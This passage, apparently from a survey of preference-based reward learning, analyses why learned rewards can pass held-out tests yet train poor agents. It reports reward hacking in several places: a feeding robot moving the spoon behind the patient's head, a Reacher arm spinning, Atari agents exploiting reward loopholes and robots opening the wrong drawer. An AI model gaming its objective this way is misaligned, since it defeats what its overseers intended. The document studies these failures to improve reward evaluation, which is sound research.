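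People don't always prefer the clip with the higher true return, even when they can see the returns. The user study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers pairs of animated robot clips, with each clip's true return above it to help with ambiguous pairs. For some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A robot that learns from such labels would score lower on the true reward but do more of what its labellers liked, so the experimenters' "true reward" may be what needs correcting.

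### Ratings, crowds and reasons

Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate clips instead of comparing them. Seven rated Reacher, a simulated arm that must touch a target and stay there, and six rated Hopper. They could choose their own scales, extend them when they saw a worse clip, and skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 grades. The researchers took 100 ratings per person for each task and fitted separate rewards for each person.

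The fit uses only the order of the grades, so it doesn't matter if one person gives a 3 where another gives a 7. The program draws one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted return, and minimises the average squared difference between rank and grade. For example, if three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The program smooths the ranks slightly so that gradient descent can improve them.

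Agents then trained on the frozen rewards. In Hopper, they reached an average true return of 1,410, compared with 724 for an earlier method that sorts predicted returns into fixed bands. In Reacher, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better, they averaged −27.7, compared with −44.6 for the earlier method. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, but replacing their ratings with simulated ones improved the results only slightly.

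The Reacher result looks weaker because the agents trained on the learned rewards did worse, on average, than the behaviour that people had rated. The rated clips were complete runs, recorded while an agent trained on the true reward, and their average return was −13.3. Agents trained with simulated ratings did little better, so human error is probably not the main cause. The participants were also a favourable sample, because seven of the eight had a background in computing or AI.

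Taranovic and colleagues instead pooled labels from ten people outside their team. Each person compared 50 pairs for each of two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and opening a door, which gave 500 comparisons per task. On the door task, PAWS with the simple network did significantly better than every method it was compared with. The labellers had a written description of the task and little reason to disagree about whether a door was opening.

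Pooling labels is riskier when the labellers want different things. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried five methods on crowd-sourced labels, and none of them predicted the preferences well. They attribute this to differences between the annotators, which their method can't represent because it assumes a single set of preferences.

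Suppose 70% of labellers always prefer a fast robot and 30% always prefer a careful one. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled labels gives the fast robot a reward lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, as if everyone had the same mild preference. Its held-out accuracy on such pairs can't exceed 70%, however many labels it is trained on. A low score could therefore come from a poor reward model or from disagreement among the labellers. Learning a separate reward for each labeller, as Kharyal and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but each reward must then be learned from one person's labels.

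Studies also differ in how they measure success. *CRED* (2026), which designs the environments used in its questions, gave participants six comparisons per task for a tabletop robot and a navigation robot. It measured how closely the learned reward correlated with a true reward defined by the task instructions. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) analysed data from 101 people recruited online and measured how much true reward a robot loses by acting on what it has learned. Lost reward is the more useful measure because it reflects the robot's behaviour.

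Someone may choose a route because it is short, smooth or far from obstacles, and a preference label doesn't show which. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for reasons as well. For each of 350 pairs of routes driven by a simulated off-road robot, people chose the better route and ticked tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward network was trained to predict both the choice and the tags.

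The researchers also tried penalising rewards that are large or change abruptly from one step to the next, which requires nothing extra from labellers. The agents trained on a hand-written task reward plus the frozen learned reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators then judged matched pairs of routes without knowing which policy had produced each route.

| Added to the preference loss | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.2 |
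|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Reasons | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Penalty | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| Reasons and penalty | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

Adding a reward learned from preferences alone did not raise the success rate above the 67.5% that agents achieved with only the task reward. Including reasons improved the success rate and, more noticeably, the annotators' judgments, but the penalty alone did at least as well on both measures. Some of the benefit of reasons may therefore come from stabilising a network trained on few labels rather than from the content of the reasons. The hand-written reward already encouraged the robot to reach the goal and penalised collisions, so agents never had to learn the task from the learned reward alone.

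## Learned rewards that pass their tests but train poor agents

Even with tens of thousands of correct simulated labels, a learned reward can predict new labels almost perfectly and still train an agent that hardly ever succeeds. Simulated labels make this failure easier to interpret than a poor score on Atari, where the people labeling clips may care about something other than the score. In that case, a poor score doesn't prove that the learning went wrong.

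### Three robot tasks

Tien and colleagues showed that learned rewards can pass their tests but train poor agents, using three simulated robot-arm tasks. In Reacher, the tip of a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and then replaced a share of its actions with random ones, from none to all. This produced 324 runs of varying quality, and comparing every run with every other gave 52,326 labelled pairs. The reward fitted to these labels correctly predicted between 93% and 98% of the labels on pairs from 60 new runs. They then trained one agent on the frozen learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps. Each result is an average over three training runs.

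| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy of the learned reward | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| Success rate, agent trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, agent trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| True return, agent trained on the learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, agent trained on the true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
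| Learned return, agent trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

In the last two rows, the unsuccessful agents collected more learned reward than the agents that could do the task, which rules out a training failure. Even a perfect training algorithm would not have produced the good policy.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the agent trained on a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons again did much worse than the one trained on the true reward, with true returns of 1,237 and 3,447. But this time the learned reward also ranked the agents in that order, at 191 and 816, so the poor result came from the training. Tien and colleagues think the learned reward was right because the true one is simple and depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs.

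More labels helped in only one of the three arm tasks. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding but left it near zero in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the success rate rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7, even though held-out accuracy improved from 94% to 97%.

The held-out test was easier than it looks because random actions caused every bad run in both the data and the test. High accuracy therefore meant that the learned reward could separate skilled runs from runs with random actions. But a trained agent consistently does whatever earns the most learned reward, which no run in the data had done.

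### The robot behind the patient's head

In Feeding, part of the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The reward model receives the spoon's position relative to the mouth as a signed number along each axis. Let *x* be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line from the face to the back of the head, with the mouth at 0. A spoon 30 cm in front of the mouth is at −30, and one 20 cm behind it is at +20.

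The distance part of the true reward behaves like −|*x*|, which is highest at the mouth. As long as the spoon stays in front, −|*x*| equals *x*. Both are −30 at the start of the approach, −5 just before the mouth and 0 at the mouth. If every recorded run stays in front, no comparison can distinguish the two formulas, however many pairs someone labels. Behind the head, at +20, −|*x*| is −20 but *x* is +20.

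In most recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, and the network learned something close to the second formula. Its reward kept rising as the spoon moved forward, even past the mouth. The reward was correctly higher for feeding the patient than for spilling food, but it was higher still for moving the spoon behind the patient's head, so the agent learned to do that.

The value of mud in the delivery example was arbitrary because the data contained no information about it. Here, the network extended a pattern that had been right almost everywhere in the data. This mistake is called causal confusion, in which a model treats something that merely accompanies good behaviour as its cause. The model rewarded moving forward because it accompanied getting closer to the mouth.

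### Irrelevant inputs, larger networks and noisy labels

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and motor effort, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. In the recorded runs, high speed was very weakly correlated with high reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose the weight is 0.01 and recorded speeds vary by 5 units. Speed then changes the reward of a step by at most 0.05, which hardly affects any comparison. But an agent that spins at 100 units earns 1 point per step from speed alone. The trained agent folded its arm and spun, even though the learned reward correctly ranked a recorded run with a folded arm below a successful reach.

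When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the Reacher agents improved greatly, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of such inputs left in. Removing the misleading input did not help in Feeding, because that input was the spoon's position, which is necessary for computing the reward.

Using a larger reward network did not reliably fix the problem. With the largest data set, Feeding agents improved steadily as the network grew, but Reacher agents improved at first and then did worse than with the smallest network. In one comparison, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the labelled data but further from it in the states the agent later visited.

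Label noise made the agents far worse, even though a simulated labeller that followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Held-out accuracy was still at least as high as with perfect labels. In some cases, a reward with 99.5% accuracy trained a worse agent than a reward with 98.5% accuracy that was learned from less data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, wrong labels fall mostly on pairs with nearly equal returns. These few errors may do so much harm because an agent relies on such fine distinctions once it has learned the basics.

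Another simulated labeller skipped every pair in which both runs were bad. The learned reward's accuracy again stayed high, but the agents trained on it were much worse. Skipping these pairs removes the only comparisons that show which bad behaviour is worse, though it seems a reasonable thing for a busy person to do.

Hidden information was the most harmful. When the reward model could not observe the food, the Feeding agent learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spill the food on the way, and it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. The full-information rate was only 60% in the main experiment, apparently because that experiment used a smaller reward network. An agent that could not observe the food but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the agent didn't need to see the food as long as its reward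 took the food into account.

In Itch Scratching, the agent still failed even when the researchers combined more data and a larger network with perfect labels, full information and no irrelevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. Performance rose drastically when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. The network could already have computed this from its other inputs, but it seems to have relied instead on cues that involve one or two variables and hold throughout a run.

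### Cues that accompany success

Data collected for practical reasons tends to contain many such cues. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with planted cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. A successful agent stops at the goal, so still water is a sign of success, but the water also stays still if the agent never moves. In the other three, the goal is usually in the same place during training, or the key that the agent must fetch is usually yellow, and these patterns disappear in the test. Because people avoid serious failures, runs with low returns made up at most 10% of the data.

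In a task with still water as the cue and lava to avoid, agents trained on rewards learned from 300 comparisons had an average return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs. This average combines two different outcomes, because some of the fitted rewards had picked up the goal and others the cue. In a further test, 6 of 25 agents failed with the standard fit, compared with 2 of 25 with IMPEC, the paper's method, which chooses informative runs to label and sorts them into a ranked list. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The standard fit became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500 comparisons, five times the original number.

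More comparisons can help here because the cue and the goal don't coincide in some of the runs. If they coincided in every run, extra labels wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated labeller prefer runs in which a robot picked up the larger of two cubes, which was always red. The fitted reward predicted 98% of new labels, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. The accuracy of a model that learned from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly choosing by colour.

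When one model learned two tasks together, with the larger cube red in one and blue in the other, its accuracy on the picking task after the swap was still only 60%. Accuracy rose to 82% when each label came with the reason "the cube is larger" and the model had to use that reason to explain the preference. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy to 91% with reasons, but only marginally improved it without them. Agents trained on these rewards showed the same pattern. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar risk for language models, where users write their own prompts and the kind of prompt can therefore correlate with the standard they use to judge the answers.

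Steps toward a goal accompany success especially reliably, and labellers tend to reward them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this can produce a poor agent. In its main example, the comparisons also reflect how promising a state is. With unlimited labels, the learned reward equals the value of each state (what the best policy can expect from there on) plus a constant. The best policy for this learned reward loses 1 point per step on average, although another policy has a positive average.

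But a reward model can use the wrong rule and still train a good agent. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted networks directly to true step rewards, which is easier than learning from trajectory labels. In one grid world, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, which it hides from view while standing on it. The network had learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible. The researchers confirmed this with made-up images. The network gave a reward of about 1 to an empty grid and about 0 to an agent standing on one goal while another was in view.

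But in a new grid with two goals, agents trained on this reward performed almost identically to agents trained on the true one. All the predicted rewards were lower, but reaching a goal still scored slightly higher than anything else. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail in a grid containing an object that deletes the goals, because the agent would go straight to that object.

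### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

Held-out pairs come from the labelled data, whereas an agent chooses among options it generates itself. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the difference on a planner, a program that searches for good actions at every step instead of learning a policy. The planner starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, generates 256 noisy variations of that policy's next 20 steps, and runs them in a simulator. It then weights each plan by exp(learned return/λ) and carries out the first action of the weighted average. A lower λ makes the planner favour plans with high learned return more strongly.

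The reward for the drawer-opening task was learned from 300 comparisons that one of the researchers made without knowing the true returns. Its held-out accuracy was 97%, the highest in the study. With a gentle search (λ = 3), the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With harder searches (λ ≤ 0.1), it never opened the drawer, because it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. The imitating policy alone opened the drawer every time, as did the hardest search when it used the true reward.

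For a gentle search, the gain in true return from favouring plans with a high learned return is approximately

gain ≈ ρ × σ × s

where σ is the spread of true returns among the candidate plans and *s* is the spread of the weights, scaled to average 1. The correlation ρ measures how well learned returns track true returns among those same plans. Held-out accuracy appears nowhere in the formula, and in the experiments it had no relation to ρ. A drawer reward fitted to 500 simulated labels had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its ρ was only 0.07, and searching with it did harm from the start. The true return was 852 when all plans had equal weight, 707 with the gentle search and 504 with the hardest one.

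The most accurate reward did worst partly because the person labelling the pairs had declared 55 of the 300 too close to judge. When a program labelled all 300 pairs by true return, the hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did so when the program labelled only the pairs that the person had decided. A planner compares plans that differ slightly, so it depends on the distinctions people find hardest, which accuracy on clear-cut pairs doesn't measure. In a window-opening task, however, a harder search helped no matter how few labels the reward was learned from.

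A planner only approximates what a trained agent does, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, 2026) found a related failure in trained robots. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained it using Robometer's scores as the reward. Robometer is a general-purpose model that has learned from comparisons of robot trajectories and scores camera images against a written instruction. On the initial policy's runs, it scored a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one 85% of the time, and training raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. Both results are usual grounds for trusting a reward. But the share of runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 11 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 14 points and the share of wrong-drawer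 runs by less than 2.

Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy. The optimal policy then multiplies each run's initial probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average of all runs, even if another outcome scores higher. Before training, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs averaged 0.61, both well above the overall average of 0.32. The overall average was low because most runs achieved little, and runs outside these two groups would have averaged about 0.18.

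| Outcome | Average score | Share before training | Predicted share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

The predictions assume that every run gets the average score of its outcome. The actual shares after training were 27% for success and 25% for the wrong drawer. Many runs achieved little and are easy to tell from successes, which also explains the 85%. Robometer picked a success over a wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time.

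The same rule predicted in advance which of three cube arrangements would mislead a robot that had to stack a red cube. Training in that arrangement raised the share of runs in which the robot stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, while in the other two the share fell to zero. The drawer result also held on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training on Robometer and in 10% after training on task completion. This isn't overoptimisation, because the true reward rose in the drawer task. The average success rate can improve while one kind of failure becomes more common.

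### Training a new agent on an old reward

When people keep labelling an agent's behaviour during training, the agent never has to rely on one fixed reward, so its good performance is weak evidence of the final reward's quality. The retraining test checks the final reward by freezing it and training a new agent on it from scratch.

Ibarz and colleagues ran this test on their nine Atari games. They took the reward from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for the same 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* they did much worse. In those three games, their return under the learned reward rose sharply while their game score collapsed, so they had found loopholes in the reward rather than failed to learn.

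The researchers trace some of these loopholes to timing. As in *Qbert*, the learned reward usually matched the true one less closely over short clips than over long stretches of play. Suppose a game gives points for picking up a key, but the reward model gives them one step too early, when the player is next to the key. A player who then picks up the key still gets the right total, but one who repeatedly steps towards the key and back can collect the reward each time. With continued labelling, clips of this behaviour would soon reach a labeller, who would mark them down. This may not always work, since in a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues the learned reward was still wrong after 50 rounds of new labels.

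McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focus on the retraining test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the first agent the sampler, because it supplies the clips for labelling, and the new agent the relearner. In HalfCheetah, they learned each reward from 2,000 simulated comparisons and varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

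When the samplers trained for longer, they performed better but the relearners performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect the mix of labelled clips is the cause. A sampler that trains for longer between rounds of labelling soon runs well, so nearly all its clips show good running. With 8 million steps, the labelled clips mostly had high true returns, while with 1 million they were spread over the whole range. A relearner starts with random movements, and a reward fitted mostly to good running gives it little information about how to improve from there.

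Their second experiment shows how a learned reward can go wrong where labels are scarce. The agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers spent most of their time there, so few labels covered the outside room, and the network happened to give some outside squares a higher reward than any inside square. McKinney and colleagues call these errors "reward delusions". With a single reward network, some relearners did better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

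When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers hardly changed. Averaging lowers the false peaks because the networks tend to make different errors where they have no data. If the errors on 200 outside squares are independent and have a standard deviation of 4, the largest will typically be about 11, more than the highest true reward of 10. If the five networks' errors are also independent of each other, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 and the largest error to about 5, which is too small to attract the agent.

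These two failures may have different causes. In the grid world, the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, so poor training can't explain the result. In HalfCheetah, the best policy for the frozen reward might still run well but be one that an agent trained from scratch can't find. Comparing the sampler's and relearner's returns under the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues do for their agents, would show whether this is the case, which can't be determined from the true returns alone.

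The data coverage explanation also has limits. In a smaller 10 by 10 grid, training the sampler for longer did not harm the relearners. And Tien and colleagues' data covered every skill level from random to expert, but their learned rewards still failed. So the data must cover both the full range of returns and the specific mistakes that the learned reward would encourage. However, someone who already knew those mistakes would have little need for the test.

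### Is such a reward a reward at all?

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward works only for the agent it was trained with, the method has really learned a policy from preferences, with the reward function as a useful aid, rather than a reward. They accept that this may not matter to someone who only needs a policy that works passably in the training environment, since that person can keep the agent and discard the reward. That would be a perfectly good outcome for the Atari games.

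The objection matters more if people expect to reuse the reward. A lab may want to use it next year to train a stronger algorithm or a different kind of network, or may want to move the task to a new environment. Relabelling everything each time would lose much of the benefit of reward learning. The objection also matters to anyone who treats the learned reward as a record of what people want. In the three Atari games where performance collapsed, the sampler's behaviour was a better record of this than the reward function.

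However, keeping only the agent may not work if it needs more training later. The sampler does well partly because its training stopped when the labelling did. If it continues training against the frozen reward, for example to adapt to a change in the environment, it may find the same loopholes a new agent would.

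## Offline benchmarks where a wrong reward also gives a good agent

An agent can also do well after training on a reward that contains no information about the task. This often happens in offline reinforcement learning. If most of the recorded behaviour is good, an agent that stays close to it will do well under almost any reward, so its success is weak evidence that the reward is accurate.

### Constant rewards

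Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked which benchmarks could test a learned reward. In 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs, they replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. They then trained agents and scored them by the true reward.

On 12 of the 17 datasets, removing the reward information lowered the agent's score by less than 20% of the range of scores. For example, on runs from a partly trained Hopper, agents scored 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the average reward and 964 with zeros. A random policy scores 18. On similar runs of HalfCheetah, the corresponding scores were 4,096, 3,984 and 3,898.

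The reward did matter in two mazes, a traffic simulation, a kitchen task and a set of random HalfCheetah runs. In the larger maze, agents scored 135 with the true reward but 31 and 35 with the two constant rewards, below the 45 of a random policy. The recorded ball rolls between randomly chosen points, so its movements don't show which destination is the goal. The kitchen task may not belong in this group, because agents trained on zeros and agents trained on the true reward both scored 0.3 after rounding.

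These scores come from an algorithm called advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions but gives each one the weight

exp( (return that followed − expected return) / β )

where β sets how strongly it favours the better actions. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR becomes plain imitation. A constant reward has the same effect if all runs are equally long. But a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so a positive constant favours staying upright, which probably explains why the average reward beat zeros on all five Hopper datasets.

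Similar scores can also mean that both agents failed. On expert HalfCheetah runs, AWR scored 468 with the true reward and 511 with the average reward, far below the 11,329 and 11,269 that another algorithm, BEAR, scored. The effect of a wrong reward also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah runs saved throughout an agent's training, replacing the true reward with a reward of zero everywhere lowered BEAR's score from 4,998 to 4,283, but lowered the score of a third algorithm, CQL, from 5,603 to −512.

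### Negated rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on three wrong rewards: the true reward multiplied by −1, all zeros, and random numbers between 0 and 1. In all, it trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on D4RL and Meta-World data.

The table shows results for ATAC, an algorithm designed to be pessimistic. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data comes from the whole training history of such a policy, and "medium-expert" data comes in equal parts from partly trained and expert policies.

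| Dataset | Plain imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium Hopper runs, all three wrong rewards trained better agents than the true reward. An agent trained to imitate the recorded runs scored far lower, so imitation can't explain this. The recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average before the robot fell, and the imitating agent lasted 541. The agent trained on the negated reward lasted 998 of a possible 1,000, although that reward penalised it for staying upright and for moving forward.

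Two choices in the experiment favoured the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of the algorithm's pessimism for each dataset and reward, and kept the one with the highest true return, which someone without the true reward couldn't measure. When they trained on wrong rewards, they also deleted the last step of every run that ended in a fall.

Deleting the final steps also makes some of the failures harder to attribute to the wrong reward. On medium runs of Walker2D, a two-legged robot, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zeros. With the final steps deleted, it scored only 2.1 even with the true reward.

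### How staying within the data replaces the reward

Many offline algorithms, like OPAC, are pessimistic about states and actions missing from the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it had to maximise the reward it was given while staying within the recorded states and actions for the whole run. They call this tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct.

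Suppose Hopper loses 1 point for every step it stays upright. An agent that could experiment would fall over at once to stop the losses. But if falls are deleted from an offline agent's data, falling leads to a state the data doesn't cover. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays upright forever loses 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If the algorithm values uncovered states at −200, the lowest value ATAC's settings would allow here, an agent that falls loses about 199 points, so the agent stays upright. If the data had included falls, the agent would have learned that falling stops the losses, and it could have fallen without leaving the data.

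Unlike the imitating agent, the pessimistic agent accounts for what follows each action. The imitating agent copies recorded actions in roughly their recorded proportions, including those that lead to a fall a second later. The pessimistic agent avoids these actions because the data run out soon afterwards. Nearly all the medium runs that stayed upright for long also moved forward, so avoiding falls was enough for a high score.

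The reward still chooses among the policies that stay within the data. A wrong reward therefore does harm only if some of those policies are bad. Li and colleagues turn this into a condition called positive data bias. Take a set of possible rewards, right or wrong. For any reward in the set, consider every policy that comes within δ of the best return achievable inside the data and whose discounted time outside the data is also at most δ. The condition is that each of these policies satisfies

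best true return − true return of the policy ≤ ε + O(δ)

where O(δ) is a term that shrinks in proportion to δ. If the data also cover the best policy, a pessimistic algorithm trained on any reward in the set loses at most about ε, plus an error that shrinks with more data and more pessimism.

Data recorded from a perfect policy meet the condition with ε = 0 for every reward, because an agent that stays within the data must act perfectly. Imperfect data can also meet the condition if longer runs are better, as they are when recording stops at each failure.

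This link does not hold in HalfCheetah, because its runs always last 1,000 steps. In the medium-expert data, an agent can stay within the data by running like either the expert or the partly trained policy. The negated reward favours the partly trained policy, which is slower, and the agent scores 41.0, close to the 40.7 of that policy's own runs. The medium-replay data for Hopper contain many ways of staying upright, so the reward matters more there too.

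In Meta-World, the result depends on how runs end in the data. Li and colleagues marked success as a permanent final state and cut off failed runs after 500 steps, so only successful runs continued indefinitely. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC then succeeded 92% of the time with the negated reward and 82% with the true reward, while plain imitation succeeded 58% of the time. On a drawer-opening task, however, ATAC succeeded only 35% of the time with a reward of zero, compared with 72% with the true reward and 88% for imitation. The standard version of Meta-World doesn't end a run on success, and its data generally lack this bias.

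### Baselines for a learned reward

We can credit a learned reward for an agent's performance only if the agent does better than agents trained on the same data without the information in that reward. Shin and colleagues' results show how much this comparison can change the conclusion. They learned rewards from simulated preferences and trained agents on those rewards with AWR. The table rescales their scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100.

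| Dataset | Learned reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 98 | 108 | 91 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 103 | 97 | 95 |
| Small maze | 94 | 13 | 10 |
| Large maze | 86 | −16 | −11 |

The other columns show that only the mazes give clear evidence that the agent learned anything from the labels, even though the learned reward did worst in the large maze by the first column. The large maze also gave a convincing result with human labels. Agents trained on 15 comparisons from one of six participants averaged between 106 and 120 points, depending on how the program chose the comparisons. Training with a reward of zero everywhere gave 35 points, and training with the true reward gave 135.

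Comparing a learned reward only with plain imitation, the most familiar baseline, isn't enough. On the medium-replay Hopper runs, random rewards score 77, which closes two thirds of the gap between imitation and the true reward. A learned reward with that score would be no better than random numbers. Training on zeros measures how much the algorithm's caution adds to imitation. Random rewards between 0 and 1 average one half, so they probably act much like a positive constant and favour long runs. The negated reward tests whether the direction of the reward matters, and it is the hardest test in Hopper because it penalises long runs.

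All of these baselines need the same tuning as the learned reward, and the margin that counts is the one over the best of them. To judge a dataset in advance, Li and colleagues propose the ratio

best achievable score / (best achievable score − lowest score with a wrong reward)

If 100 is the best achievable score, the ratio for ATAC is about 12 on the medium Hopper runs and 1.7 on the medium-expert HalfCheetah runs. A high ratio means that the dataset is of little use for telling a good reward from a bad one.

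Another check keeps the same data but changes the goal. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random 200-step runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it. They used preferences over these runs to train three agents, one to balance the pole and two to swing it in opposite directions.

| Goal | Steps per run in the data | Steps per run after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Swing it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
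| Swing it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

Training on zeros would have produced the same policy for all three goals, so the differences must come from the preferences.

Comparing a learned reward with the true one can also show that a task depends on the quality of the reward. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, made this comparison on two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. They gave the same pre-trained system either the true reward or one fitted to preferences, and the fitted reward led to much lower returns.

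*PrefMoE* (2026) and *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also still use D4RL. Both include its medium-expert and medium-replay datasets, which differ greatly in how well they test a reward. With ATAC, an all-zero reward matched the true reward on the medium-expert Hopper data but scored 36 points lower on the medium-replay data. The baselines in *PrefMoE* include three other methods of learning a reward. If one learned reward consistently beats another on the same data, the reward affects the score, but only a comparison with a trivial reward shows how much of the score depends on it.

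The question matters most when there are very few labels. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) reports strong results on Meta-World tasks with as few as ten labeled comparisons. Its method also makes the agent more cautious by reducing the discount factor wherever its estimates of future reward disagree. Training on a negated reward with the same discounting method would show how much of the success comes from the ten labels.

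### Training on an imperfect reward

The positive bias in the data that makes these benchmarks poor tests of a reward helps anyone who has to train on an imperfect one. Under the conditions of the theorem, offline training finds a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. A team that doubts its reward can therefore work on the data instead, for example by recording only competent operators and stopping each recording when something goes wrong.

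The same idea can replace an explicit penalty for unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets of simulated robots and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised method on each task. But it exceeded the limit by a factor of three to six on tasks that involve driving in circles, so deleting unsafe steps doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

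Relying on the data in this way conflicts with the usual advice to collect varied data. Wider coverage allows a better policy if the reward is right, but it also lets the agent learn more of the bad policies that score well under a wrong reward.

The data can also favour behaviour that people do not want. If every recorded delivery crossed the lawn, a cautious robot would keep crossing it even if the reward correctly penalised the damage, and relabelling the runs would not help. The protection also does not extend to online training, where an agent can leave the recorded states. The feeding robot did this when it moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

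## Measuring a learned reward before training on it

Training an agent is a slow way to test a learned reward, and the result can mislead. The agent may do badly because the training was poor, or do well because of the data rather than the reward. The result may also hold in only one environment. For example, suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent chooses A as it should, and the error goes unnoticed until A is unavailable and the agent chooses C over B.

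Evaluating a learned reward would take less computation if some measure of the reward itself predicted how well an agent trained on it would do. Some measures count how often the reward agrees with people's choices, while others compute its distance from the true reward.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

Held-out accuracy doesn't measure the size of differences in reward, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 100. It also depends entirely on which pairs someone collected. These two limitations explain how a reward with 97% accuracy could train Reacher agents that succeeded only 10% of the time.

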